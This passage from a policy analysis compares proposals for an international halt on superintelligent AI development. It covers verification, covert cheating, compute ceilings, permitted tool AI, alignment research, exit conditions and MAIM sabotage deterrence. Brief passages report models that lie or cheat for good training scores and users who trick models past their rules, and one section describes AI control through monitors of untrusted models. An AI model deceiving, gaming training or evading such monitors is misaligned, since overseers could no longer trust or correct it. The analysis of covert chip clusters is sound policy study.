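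The choice of compute target matters just as much. The same 10,000 chips would exceed MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, but the resulting model would be far behind today's best. A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would roughly match them. Nobody knows how much effective compute building a superintelligence would take, so the formula can be used to estimate how fast a halt erodes but not when it fails.

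### How a rival's head start shrinks

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan asks how much time a country would have to respond if its rival secretly resumed development, and whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to use that time.

His model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both move along a scale from AI that automates the engineering work of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month and at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. This contribution shrinks as the gap narrows, so if the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to make up the six-month lag.

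If both countries pause, the gap between their best models stays the same while their compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. Under these assumptions, a follower that starts cheating one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7 months. Comparing the two countries' best models during the pause would not reveal that the catch-up time had shortened.

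Gan combines this with a game much like the one between Washington and Beijing. Keeping the deal is worth 2.5 to each country, racing is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. A country caught cheating in time gets 1, because the other side resumes development. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32 per cent. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32 per cent requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, so halving the window means monitoring must produce findings at twice the rate.

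Each country also weighs the cost of monitoring against the 1.5 points it gains by not racing. At the cost Gan assumes, neither will pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating once the window is shorter than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, governments could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than pay for it.

The result changes sharply if the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and no longer learns from it, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the first day. As compute grows, the catch-up time falls to 2.4 months after a year and 1.2 after two. At Gan's original monitoring cost, such rivals could never make a deal. At half that cost they could, but by his formula the deal would last only about five months.

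### What this means for a five-year pause

Plan A would pause development from 2035 to 2040, three times as long as the deal in Gan's main example could last. Extending his equations to month 60 gives the leader only about one month to notice a violation and respond, which would require roughly 11 times as much monitoring as on the first day. If restarting development took two months, the leader could not respond in time even if it noticed the violation immediately.

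Gan's growth rate is too fast to last five years. Compute that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in that time, and power stations could hardly keep up. If it doubled once a year instead, the same equations would keep the deal going for roughly three and a half years, which is still short of five. Plan A also lets Chinese firms catch up before the pause begins, which brings the two countries closer to Gan's harder case.

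Gan finds that if both countries also commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the deal's limit moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause in his example. A two-month delay in restarting brings it down to month 10.9. The AI Futures Project could reasonably answer that Plan A includes much stronger inspections than Gan's deal and would make them cheaper over time, but their cost would have to fall faster than the window shrank.

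The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and he does not present them as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He also sets a low bar for successful cheating, since the follower only has to overtake the leader's frozen models. In his own example, a follower does so during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first. If reaching the top first were all that mattered, that follower would gain nothing by cheating.

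The threat to restart the race is meant to stop both sides from cheating, but it can fail if racing is too dangerous. When Gan replaces his mild risk figures with the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, as MIRI does, can't easily rely on a promise to start building it again, so they need penalties that don't involve racing.

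### Why Plan A expects more than a decade

Astral Codex Ten puts the time a covert project would need for a decisive advantage at "north of a decade", while Gan's follower needs a year or less. The figures differ mainly because they describe different projects.

| Estimate | What the cheat has | What it has to reach | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula above, with progress of 1.5 to 3 times a year | 10,000 H100-equivalents | A model equal to one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP at the start | 2.1 to 3.5 years |
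| *Agreements Have a Clock* | A national programme whose compute keeps growing | The rival's frozen models, six months ahead | 12 months at the start of a pause, 5.7 after two years |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | About 500,000 H100-equivalents | An intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage | More than a decade |

By the formula, Plan A's covert project would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months, so it has enough chips for one large training run but too few for everything that comes after. Roughly half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents do AI research, and the covert project has about 1/200 of that amount. One reader asked how such a project could need ten years to do what the racing companies would have done in about one. An author replied that compute drives most progress, and that the two governments deliberately improve AI through larger training runs instead of better methods.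 A covert project could copy a better method but could not reproduce a larger run.

The hidden stock of chips also stays roughly constant in Plan A, because auditors in the chip factories send every new chip to a monitored site. In Gan's model, a cheater's computing power keeps growing. If the factory audits worked, a covert project would gain little from a long pause except better methods, and most of the progress that Gan models as limiting a halt would stop.

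Gan's figures would still apply to a country that openly expelled the inspectors and turned its declared chips over to research. The researcher Tom Davidson calls this stock of chips "dry tinder". He objects that the scenario builds up a great deal of compute that a government could quickly redirect if the rules broke down, according to *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work from the AI Futures Project. The list suggests a version that limits compute more and algorithms less, and notes that this would be easier to enforce. The scenario currently relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres to protect against an open breakout.

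The decade is therefore the less reliable figure for planning. It depends on the factory audits, on finding nearly all the existing chips, and on a model of covert research whose developers call it substantially uncertain. Politics could also end the deal sooner. Astral Codex Ten notes that START and New START held for a few decades but the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and advises governments to finish what they want to do under the deal within a decade or two.

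How long a halt can hold also depends on how advanced AI is when it begins. *AI breakout time* argues that a higher ceiling leaves a violator less progress to make and gives it better AI to help, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous abilities takes less time than the fifth before. Existing AI would also need less inspection. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, would leave the use of today's models unrestricted because they are not catastrophically dangerous. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor what people used it for and check even small clusters that could run it. Plan A pauses at AI that matches the best human experts, so a violator would start closer to dangerous abilities, and inspection would have to be heavier, than if the halt began with today's AI.

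### Thresholds that fall over time

The simplest way to offset better methods is to lower the compute ceiling at the same rate. If methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year, MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²³ after five years. Sixteen H100s working at 40 per cent of top speed, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored site, could do that much computation in eight months. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹, which a single H100 could reach in four months. That is below the level at which MIRI's agreement starts to monitor training.

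A falling ceiling would therefore protect less and impose heavier burdens each year. Inspectors would have to cover smaller clusters, and eventually the computers of ordinary universities and firms. Some research projects that were legal one year would be crimes the next. MIRI's voting rules would also let either superpower block a cut to the ceiling. Once academic hardware can train a dangerous model, an agreement between distrustful countries would be impossible, according to Astral Codex Ten, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines.

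*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, is more hopeful about tracking the chips themselves. It accepts that stealing enough chips in transit gets easier as the required cluster shrinks, but finds no particular size at which tracking stops working. To compensate, it proposes tracking chipmaking equipment as well. It argues that a factory for advanced AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. It also proposes stopping production at any plant that inspectors can't track and, in the worst case, stopping all production of new chips.

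The other way to keep the ceiling useful is to slow the improvement in methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) concludes that governments may have to restrict research as well as compute, depending on how advanced AI is by then. The table of hidden clusters suggests that if progress slowed from 3 times to 1.5 times a year, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would have to work four and a half years longer.

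Inspectors could look for banned research by running automatic classifiers over prompts and answers on monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* explains that this gives strong assurance only if nearly every relevant cluster is monitored, because running a model takes few chips. The classifiers would also read the private requests of millions of people who have no interest in AI research.

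### Replacing the chips

The "hardwired" pause of October 2026 would remove the chips that make a restart possible. Training, unlike inference, requires chips to work out how each weight contributed to the error, change billions of weights slightly, and repeat this a huge number of times. An inference-only chip leaves out or restricts what those steps need.

In the most extreme design, the model's weights are part of the chip. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes one such chip, made by Taalas, a company that AMD agreed to buy in August. The chip runs a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, at almost 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's chips, and uses about 200 watts. The owner can make small adjustments to the model, but a new model needs a new chip. Companies have had little reason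 to buy such chips while better models appear every few months. Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday argue in Mint that a pause would give them one, because the approved model would stay current for years.

Under the plan, factories would first stop making chips that can train frontier models. Governments would register existing chips of this kind and check that nobody used them for training, and owners would replace them with inference-only chips as those became available.

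The plan relies on a few suppliers that would be hard to replace in secret. ASML's most advanced machines take 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship, and their mirrors come from one German company, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from few places. Holliday told Nautilus that a halt would need both the United States and China to last the full ten years. Fithian thought a superpower that refused to join could be slowed a lot but would be much harder to stop.

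The hardwired pause would remove the stockpile of training chips that Davidson compares to dry tinder. A government that broke the agreement in its eighth year would have warehouses full of chips that couldn't train a rival model, and would have to start making training chips again before it could race. The window that shrinks in Gan's model would instead widen as the old chips disappeared.

The proposal acknowledges that whether its pause would last a decade depends on how fast training methods improve. GPT-6 Astra probably took about 100,000 chips for five months. If methods improved 1.5 times a year, the same result would take about 13,000 chips after five years and 1,700 after ten. If they improved threefold a year, it would take about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. A country could easily hide two thousand old chips, which would be enough at either rate after ten years.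 But the threefold estimate comes from years when laboratories had more chips for experiments every month. The pause would take those chips away, so progress would probably slow, though nobody has measured by how much.

Fithian and his colleagues suggest permitting some research on training in internationally governed "scientific preserves," where declared projects could use training chips openly. This would let useful science continue, but it would also produce better methods that a covert project could copy.

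The early years would be the most dangerous. Factories might need about four years to produce enough chips of a new design, according to the estimate for stronger built-in controls in MIRI's draft. Until then, old chips would do most of the world's AI work, and inspectors would need the same registers and monitoring equipment as under any other halt. Fithian accepts that the verification tools are still in development. In the meantime, he relies on any worthwhile violation being large, since a cheat would have to keep hundreds of thousands of chips training for months or years while pretending to run a profitable service.

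The costs would fall mainly on chip owners and users. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, retiring a million chips early would lose owners up to $31 billion, though less if they waited until the chips wore out. Fixing a serious flaw in a model built into silicon, such as a way to make it help with weapons, might require replacing the chip instead of updating software. Companies with approved models could also charge high prices for a decade without fear of a better competitor, and Eichengreen and his colleagues want regulators to prevent that.

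An approved model running on very fast inference-only chips could still suggest new training methods and write the code to test them, although running the tests would take training chips. Governments would have to restrict this use too, or the hardware that protected the pause would help researchers design a way around it.

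## The final phase: permitted AI, safety research and the end of the halt

People would accept a long halt more readily if the AI they could still use did most of what they wanted. All the plans permit a good deal of AI, but they draw the boundary in different places. MIRI's agreement restricts making new models, so people could keep using those that existed when it took effect. ControlAI's plan restricts what models can do, regardless of when they were made. Aguirre's plan does some of both, and Plan A lets companies improve their models until the mid-2030s.

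### Useful AI under human control

Aguirre gives the fullest account of what tool AI would look like. It could combine general and specialized abilities. For example, a developer with a fixed compute budget might use half of it for general training and half for training in a single field. The resulting system could be roughly as capable as a human generalist, with superhuman skill in that field.

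Several tools could work together. In a drug laboratory, one model might propose molecules and another predict which would be toxic, while ordinary software kept the records and a chemist chose what to make. No single part would come close to AGI. Aguirre wants the parts to communicate in a form people can read, even if a private code would be faster. He accepts that such a system may take more engineering than one huge network, but argues that a compute cap would make the extra work worthwhile. The weakness is that a company in a hurry could replace the chemist with another model, and the combination might then amount to AGI.

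In Aguirre's account, human control means that people make the important decisions and that any autonomous part comes with a guarantee, which is a numerical probability of failure together with a reason to believe it. Aircraft makers already supply such numbers. Aguirre hopes mathematical proof can provide guarantees for AI. Engineers can already apply it to short programs and simple properties. They might prove that the software around a model always cuts its connections when an operator presses the stop button, but this would not rule out the model persuading the operator not to press it.

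Tool AI would still need policing. Aguirre would strictly limit which models developers may publish, because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. He asks whether people could manage powerful tools and answers "maybe".

### One drug project under four sets of rules

Suppose a company is developing a treatment for a virus and wants three AI tools. The smallest predicts the shapes of proteins. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold, such a tool, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could perform in about nine hours. The second tool designs new proteins. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale, an American company, trained one such model, ESM3, with about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The third is a general agent that reads the literature, plans experiments, trains small prediction models on the results and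 orders the next round of tests from an automated laboratory.

| Tool | MIRI agreement | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-shape predictor | No report or approval | No conditions on training; perhaps a safety case before release | No training licence; its limits are fairly easy to show | Allowed |
| New protein designer the size of ESM3 | Just over the ceiling, so it needs an exception that Washington or Beijing can veto | No registration, but a higher tier if it could help design a virus | No training licence, but the developer must show what it can't do | Allowed |
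| General agent | Existing agents stay in use; no stronger successor | Top permitted tier, unless a scientist approves each step | Probably banned | Allowed, and improving until 2035 |

MIRI's agreement is the strictest on the protein designer, although that is much the safer of the two larger tools. The coalition's technical body can make exceptions for medical technology, so the company might get permission. It would also have to use training methods on the approved list, which would not include a new kind of network for proteins. Yet the same agreement would let the company keep prompting the general agent in new ways and retrain it with up to 10²³ FLOP.

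Under *A Narrow Path*, by contrast, the company could train the protein designer without a licence but would probably lose the agent because of the ban on "unbounded" AI. The agent also trains prediction models. Read literally, the ban on one "found system" improving another forbids this, even though a model of how a molecule binds to a virus has nothing to do with superintelligence. ControlAI would need to add an exception for cases like this, or scientists would have to train the small models themselves.

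Under Aguirre's tiers, the answer depends on how the company uses the agent. If the agent acts alone, the developer must guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm. If a scientist approves each step, the developer could argue that the system is strong in only two of the three properties. The system would then need registration, audits and a safety case that satisfied the authorities in every country where people could use it. As an exception to his scheme, Aguirre would put an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive, because its knowledge would be dangerous if misused.

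Plan A would benefit the company most in the 2030s, when an AI as good as the best human scientists could run much of the project. The candidate drug would still need human trials, which usually take years, so better AI would speed up the search for a drug more than the process as a whole.

### What a halt gives up

MIRI's researchers and Aguirre both admit that a halt would forgo benefits, but neither quantifies the loss. Aguirre writes that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He argues that medicine has plenty of gifted researchers who need better tools, and that a cure is of little use in a society that AI has helped to wreck. He adds that waiting loses little, because almost everyone would still be there to enjoy the benefits later.

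He cites two economists in support. Michael Webb, who used to work at DeepMind, said that models of GPT-4's generation were "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth", even if nobody trained anything larger. Companies in late 2026 have much stronger models, which helps his case. But Webb assumed that developers could keep building and adjusting models of GPT-4's size. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow this. MIRI's ceiling is about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, and its restrictions on research would prevent many of the improvements Webb had in mind.

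Modelling by Anton Korinek and colleagues suggests that wages rise as AI takes over some of the tasks in people's jobs, then collapse once it can do nearly all of them. Output keeps growing, but the gains no longer reach people through their pay. On this view, a halt at the right moment would spare workers a loss, though the modelling doesn't show when that moment is.

The claim that almost everyone could wait is weaker for a long halt than for a short one. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it existed. Each year of delay would then lead to 30 million preventable deaths, nearly 0.4 per cent of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting only those people, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by nearly 4 percentage points, and a thirty-year halt would be worthwhile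 if it lowered that chance by about 11 points.

MIRI considers extinction the most likely outcome, so it could easily accept either figure. On these numbers, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could defend the shorter halt but not the longer one. The calculation is too harsh on a halt because it ignores that tool AI would save some of the same lives and that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Anyone who gives much weight to future people will accept a far longer wait.

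### Research that continues and research that stops

Article VIII of the agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves research on particular applications open, but it doesn't mention alignment. Whether an alignment project could go ahead would depend on whether officials thought it also made general AI more capable.

The restrictions cover methods that change a model's weights, including the choice of training data, but not methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompting. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new way of prompting could make an old model much stronger, and they want the technical body to keep testing for this. Finding such an improvement would not break the rules, but it might lead to a lower compute ceiling for everyone.

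Safety research is hard to separate from capability research because the same discovery often serves both. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes. In this technique, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the better ones. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The technique went into ChatGPT and helped set off the commercial race. Under MIRI's rules, officials might reasonably have approved it as safety research or banned it as a way of getting more from less compute.

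Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, raises the same difficulty, since learning which parts of a network matter to its performance also shows what a design that needs less compute could leave out. The need for approval could also delay research meant only to weaken AI. Aguirre mentions training models to be poor at planning so that people couldn't easily turn them into agents, but this would take a new training method, which larger runs couldn't use until officials approved it.

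Biologists drew such a line at the Asilomar conference in 1975, where they agreed on voluntary guidelines for the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out certain experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. The line is harder to draw in AI, because a committee can recognise a dangerous microbe by name but may learn what a training method can do only after someone has tried it. Scher and colleagues expect the restrictions to be fairly broad within AI but hope they will hardly affect other fields.

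The research programme in Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* starts with measurement. A mature science of intelligence, a subject Miotti discussed on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, would let developers predict what a model could do before training it. They would then use safe-by-design engineering to build limits into a system from the start, whereas today they mostly train a powerful model first and teach it to refuse harmful requests afterwards.

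Such a science would also improve the halt. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, and use compute only as a substitute. But a reliable measure of intelligence would give developers a score to aim at, so ControlAI's programme would face the same awkward boundary as MIRI's.

### Whether alignment can advance without stronger models

Plan A would build stronger models during its pause and use them for alignment research. Supporters argue that this research needs not only years of human effort but also capable AI assistants, computing power for experiments, and models advanced enough to show the problems researchers are trying to solve. They conclude that a ban on most AI research would slow alignment badly.

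Scher and colleagues consider this an irresponsible gamble. OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, aimed to automate alignment research, and this remains a focus at Anthropic. According to Scher and colleagues, no company has published a detailed plan for doing it. Their main argument is that an AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem quickly, while one strong enough to solve it may be too dangerous to use. The people in charge would also have to know either that the AI was aligned with them or that they could get honest work out of it anyway.

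Supporters of Plan A reply that people can use an AI they don't trust. In an approach called AI control, developers restrict what a model can access, have other models monitor it and check samples of its work. How well this succeeds depends on how easily people can check the results. A simple program can confirm that a mathematical proof is valid, whoever wrote it, so untrusted AI could help a great deal with the proofs Aguirre wants. But the decision to end the halt would rest on arguments that are harder to check, such as an argument that a training method will still be safe in a much smarter model. People would have to judge these arguments on their merits, perhaps when the author understands the subject better than they do.

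Scher and colleagues think the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only in AI so advanced that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If so, Plan A's supporters are right that experiments below 10²⁴ FLOP would miss the most important problems, but the experiments that would reveal them would be as dangerous as MIRI fears. Researchers would then need theory good enough to predict how systems would behave before anyone built them, which is close to what ControlAI's Phase 2 is meant to produce.

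The practical difference is smaller than it was when MIRI published its draft. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers judged that existing models couldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence. The leading agents of late 2026 are far better research assistants, and they would stay in use under a halt agreed now. Alignment researchers would have some of the help that Plan A promises, though people doing forbidden research would have it too.

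The agreement's exemptions for safety tests could narrow the gap further. A team that had run out of computing power could apply for one, an independent panel could confirm that no smaller experiment would be enough, and the coalition could supply a data centre for that one project. Large experiments would be rare under MIRI's agreement and routine under Plan A. Much of the dispute is about which approach would let governments notice a dangerous result in time.

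### What would end the halt

| Plan | Evidence required | Who decides | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Years of success on alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, controls on misuse and theft | The United States and China, by consensus | None; possibly decades |
| Aguirre | Strong safety guarantees, ideally provable, and a worldwide public discussion | The international agency and the treaty's signatories | None |
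| *A Narrow Path* | A science that can measure intelligence, and engineering that keeps AI within set limits | The institutions created in Phase 1 | Protection for at least 20 years |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Confidence that the best AIs are aligned | The United States and China | 2040 in the scenario |

Scher and colleagues present their conditions as open to debate and add that governments may also want to deal with unemployment, the concentration of power and the danger of war before they lift the restrictions. A long list protects against a hasty restart, but it also gives a government content with the halt many reasons to refuse. Both superpowers must consent to any change in the agreement, so either one could keep the halt going if it expected to lose the next race, whatever the evidence.

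The evidence would be hard to judge. Developers have not solved problems that Scher and colleagues consider far easier. Users can still trick frontier models into ignoring their rules, and models sometimes lie or cheat to get a good score in training. A record of success might begin with models that resisted all such tricks for several years. But those models would have been trained under the ceiling, so any claim that a superintelligence would behave as well would still be a prediction.

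Agreement among experts may be just as far off. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent risk unacceptable and note that other industries guard against dangers hundreds of times less likely. If the halt could end only when AI met that standard, the risk would have to be well below 0.1 per cent, and nobody knows how to measure the risk from AI so finely.

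The earlier arithmetic suggests a less demanding rule. If each year of delay causes the deaths of 0.4 per cent of the people now alive, another year is worth having only while it lowers the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. Governments would have to estimate how fast the risk was falling, which is also difficult, but they could end the halt without first proving superintelligence safe. Aguirre's standard is higher. Engineers can prove things only about short programs today, so if he insisted on proof, the cap might never rise and tool AI would be permanent. He would not consider this a failure, because he thinks people may decide never to go further.

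Critics of MIRI's agreement say it has no exit plan. Its defenders answer that it has conditions for exit and a council that can apply them once developers present credible safety cases, and that rules written now would only constrain people who will know more. The defenders are right about the procedure, but the critics are more persuasive when they argue that the agreement slows the research needed to meet the conditions. The draft does little to address this. Article III lists seven technical divisions for the coalition, including ones for chip tracking, research controls and legal matters, but none for alignment research. The director-general could create one. The exit plan would be much more believable if the treaty gave that division a budget and a reserved supply of computing power from the first day.

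Some supporters of a long halt hope that genetics or brain technology will make people more intelligent and therefore better at the problem. Plan A's supporters treat this as a fallback if their AIs turn out to be untrustworthy. This approach would take decades even if it worked.

### Restarting after a long halt

Plan A's supporters also argue that a long halt followed by a quick restart could be more dangerous than slow, steady progress, because chips and ideas would pile up during the halt. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every two years to meet demand for permitted models, and methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year despite the research ban. After ten years, developers would have 32 times as many chips and methods about 58 times as efficient, giving them about 1,850 times as much effective compute. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. If the limits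 then disappeared, a company could make nearly two jumps of that size at once, with no experience of anything in between.

Article VI of MIRI's draft partly addresses this by letting the two leading governments cap the yearly production of AI chips. The cap would allow for replacements and a modest expansion, so most of the 32-fold growth in the example would not happen. The "hardwired" pause would leave far fewer training chips to restart with.

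Governments could also end the halt slowly. If they raised the ceiling threefold at a time, they would need seven steps to get from 10²⁴ FLOP past Aguirre's 10²⁷. At each step, researchers would predict what the new models could do, train a few under supervision and compare the results with their predictions. A wrong prediction would be a reason to stop. If each step took a year, the restart would be about as gradual as Plan A's supporters could want. Governments able to maintain a halt should also be able to manage these steps.

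The objection is much stronger if the halt collapses. Supporters of Plan A report that the regime often broke down in their war games of a long halt. They also expect a deal to become harder to keep over 30 years, as governments change and more countries become able to build advanced AI. A sudden collapse would free the accumulated chips for use with no ceiling. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders might also abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence first if they feared that a covert project was close to success.

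Plan A has the same weakness, and a collapse during its five-year pause would be worse, because the race would restart from much stronger AI. Steady progress before 2035 would give people practice with each new generation of models, but it would also narrow the gap to superintelligence that makes a collapse survivable. Under either plan, governments would do well to agree on the size and pace of the restart when they sign, before they know which of them will be ahead when it begins.

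## If negotiations stall: fallbacks and deterrence

Talks on a halt could fail, or a member could leave after a halt has begun. Some of the plans provide for these outcomes, but others barely do. The main rival strategy starts without a treaty. Its supporters expect the great powers to deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close.

### What the plans provide

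Aguirre has the simplest fallback, which lets the United States lift its pause if other countries refuse to follow. The registration and licensing rules in his second step could stay in force after the pause ended, so a president could let companies train above 10²⁷ FLOP again and still require an approved safety plan for each run. If some countries did sign an agreement, they would restrict sales of high-end chips to countries that stayed out.

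By September 2026, Aguirre was calling for countries to act without waiting for others. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) wrote that every country must immediately license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt recursive self-improvement and keep companies that can't meet basic safety requirements out of its market. Two days earlier, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The bill from Sanders and Casar would also apply regardless of what other countries do.

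Finland or Barbados would lose little by maintaining a ban alone, because neither trains frontier models, and the ban would still let them exclude dangerous products. If the United States maintained one alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, according to MIRI's 2025 estimate. After that, the ban would still prevent American developers from causing an accident but not Chinese developers, and pressure to repeal it would grow every month.

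Two other plans build the fallback into hardware. Plan A puts data centres where the other side could seize them, and under the "hardwired" pause, a government that breaks the deal would have no chips to race with. *A Narrow Path* gives less guidance, because it leaves sanctions until Phase 1, and a country whose rivals never joined would have to improvise. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty helps only while its members stay in it.

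### Withdrawal and force under the MIRI agreement

The agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed terms for both cases. A member may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording from older arms treaties. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and spend that time giving up or disabling its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

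Brazil might comply with this, but it is hard to imagine the United States doing so. It would have to place its chips under control approved by the Executive Council, whose only other founding member is China. The 12-month notice period is also longer than the 289 days that 100,000 H100s would need to reach Aguirre's cap, so a superpower that gave notice and expelled the inspectors the same day could match today's best models before the period ended. The main barrier to leaving is how the other members would respond.

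Under Article XII, any member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a country or company is building superintelligence, or is about to. These range from cyberattacks and chip seizures to military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, members must first try trade or financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and other members promise not to retaliate.

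The article has a gap in the cases that matter most, those involving the United States or China. A member can attack without the Executive Council's permission, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. Since the council works by consensus, it could not find an American strike unjustified unless the United States agreed. An appeal to the Security Council would also fail if the suspect were China or the United States, because both have a veto.

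The legal basis is also disputed. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Many governments deny that the article covers a threat that is still developing. Members could agree to treat such strikes as lawful, but their agreement would not bind a country that had never joined, and such a country might well be the target.

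Scher and colleagues cite three precedents: the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these cases show what a coalition could do to a smaller state but reveal little about what it could do to China or the United States.

Many treaties leave all this unwritten, but Scher and colleagues made it explicit in the draft because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and think written limits make abuse less likely. The idea is older than the draft. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, wrote in 2023 that countries that signed a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

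### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts with deterrence rather than an agreement. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction. Schmidt used to run Google, and Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit.

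According to the argument for deterrence, a country that alone controlled superintelligence could develop weapons fast enough to dominate everyone else, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Because other powers would lose either way, they would try to stop the project before it finished. Once each government understood this, none would expect a bid for dominance to succeed, so none would make one.

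The threatened actions would escalate. A government would start by spying, then covertly spoil a training run or attack a data centre's computers, and consider physical attacks only if those measures failed. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier projects are easy targets for now because their data centres cost billions and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, their security is lax, and they depend on fragile supply chains.

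MAIM can work only if each government can see roughly how far its rivals have got, has a believable way to damage their projects, and shares with them some idea of what would provoke an attack. The clearest red line in the proposal is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no people involved. To keep these conditions in place, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss red lines, agree on a ladder of responses, allow inspections and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals panic.

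Deterrence complicates security, since security that keeps out a foreign government also keeps out criminals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the narrow range that deterrence requires. Security has to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it.

### Would the threat be believed?

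Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made the best-known case against MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary, and Mazarr later restated it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that nobody could say when to attack. They warned that each side would watch the other with growing paranoia, and that the outcome could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

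The number of targets matters less if the aim is only to delay one project. The leading developer's largest cluster may be a single site, and spoiling a few months of training there would not require hitting hundreds of other sites. But American companies have many other clusters and could move the work. RAND's objection is therefore much stronger against using sabotage to impose a lasting halt than against using it to cause a delay.

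The scores from the earlier game, 0 for losing the race and 1 for returning to ordinary racing, show when a threat is believable. Suppose China could stop an American project by sabotage, but thought there was a chance *q* that war would follow and scored war at −10. Sabotage would then score 1 − 11*q* on average, which beats losing only if *q* is below about 9 per cent. If China expected defeat to be as bad as war, sabotage would be worthwhile at almost any risk. The threat is therefore credible only from a government that already believes superintelligence would destroy it as a power.

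RAND researchers also argued that the threat might not deter anyone even if rivals believed it, because a government loses its programme whether it halts or is attacked, and so may as well try to continue. This matters in the game, where keeping a halt was worth 3 and the payoff for getting caught determines how likely detection must be to deter cheating.
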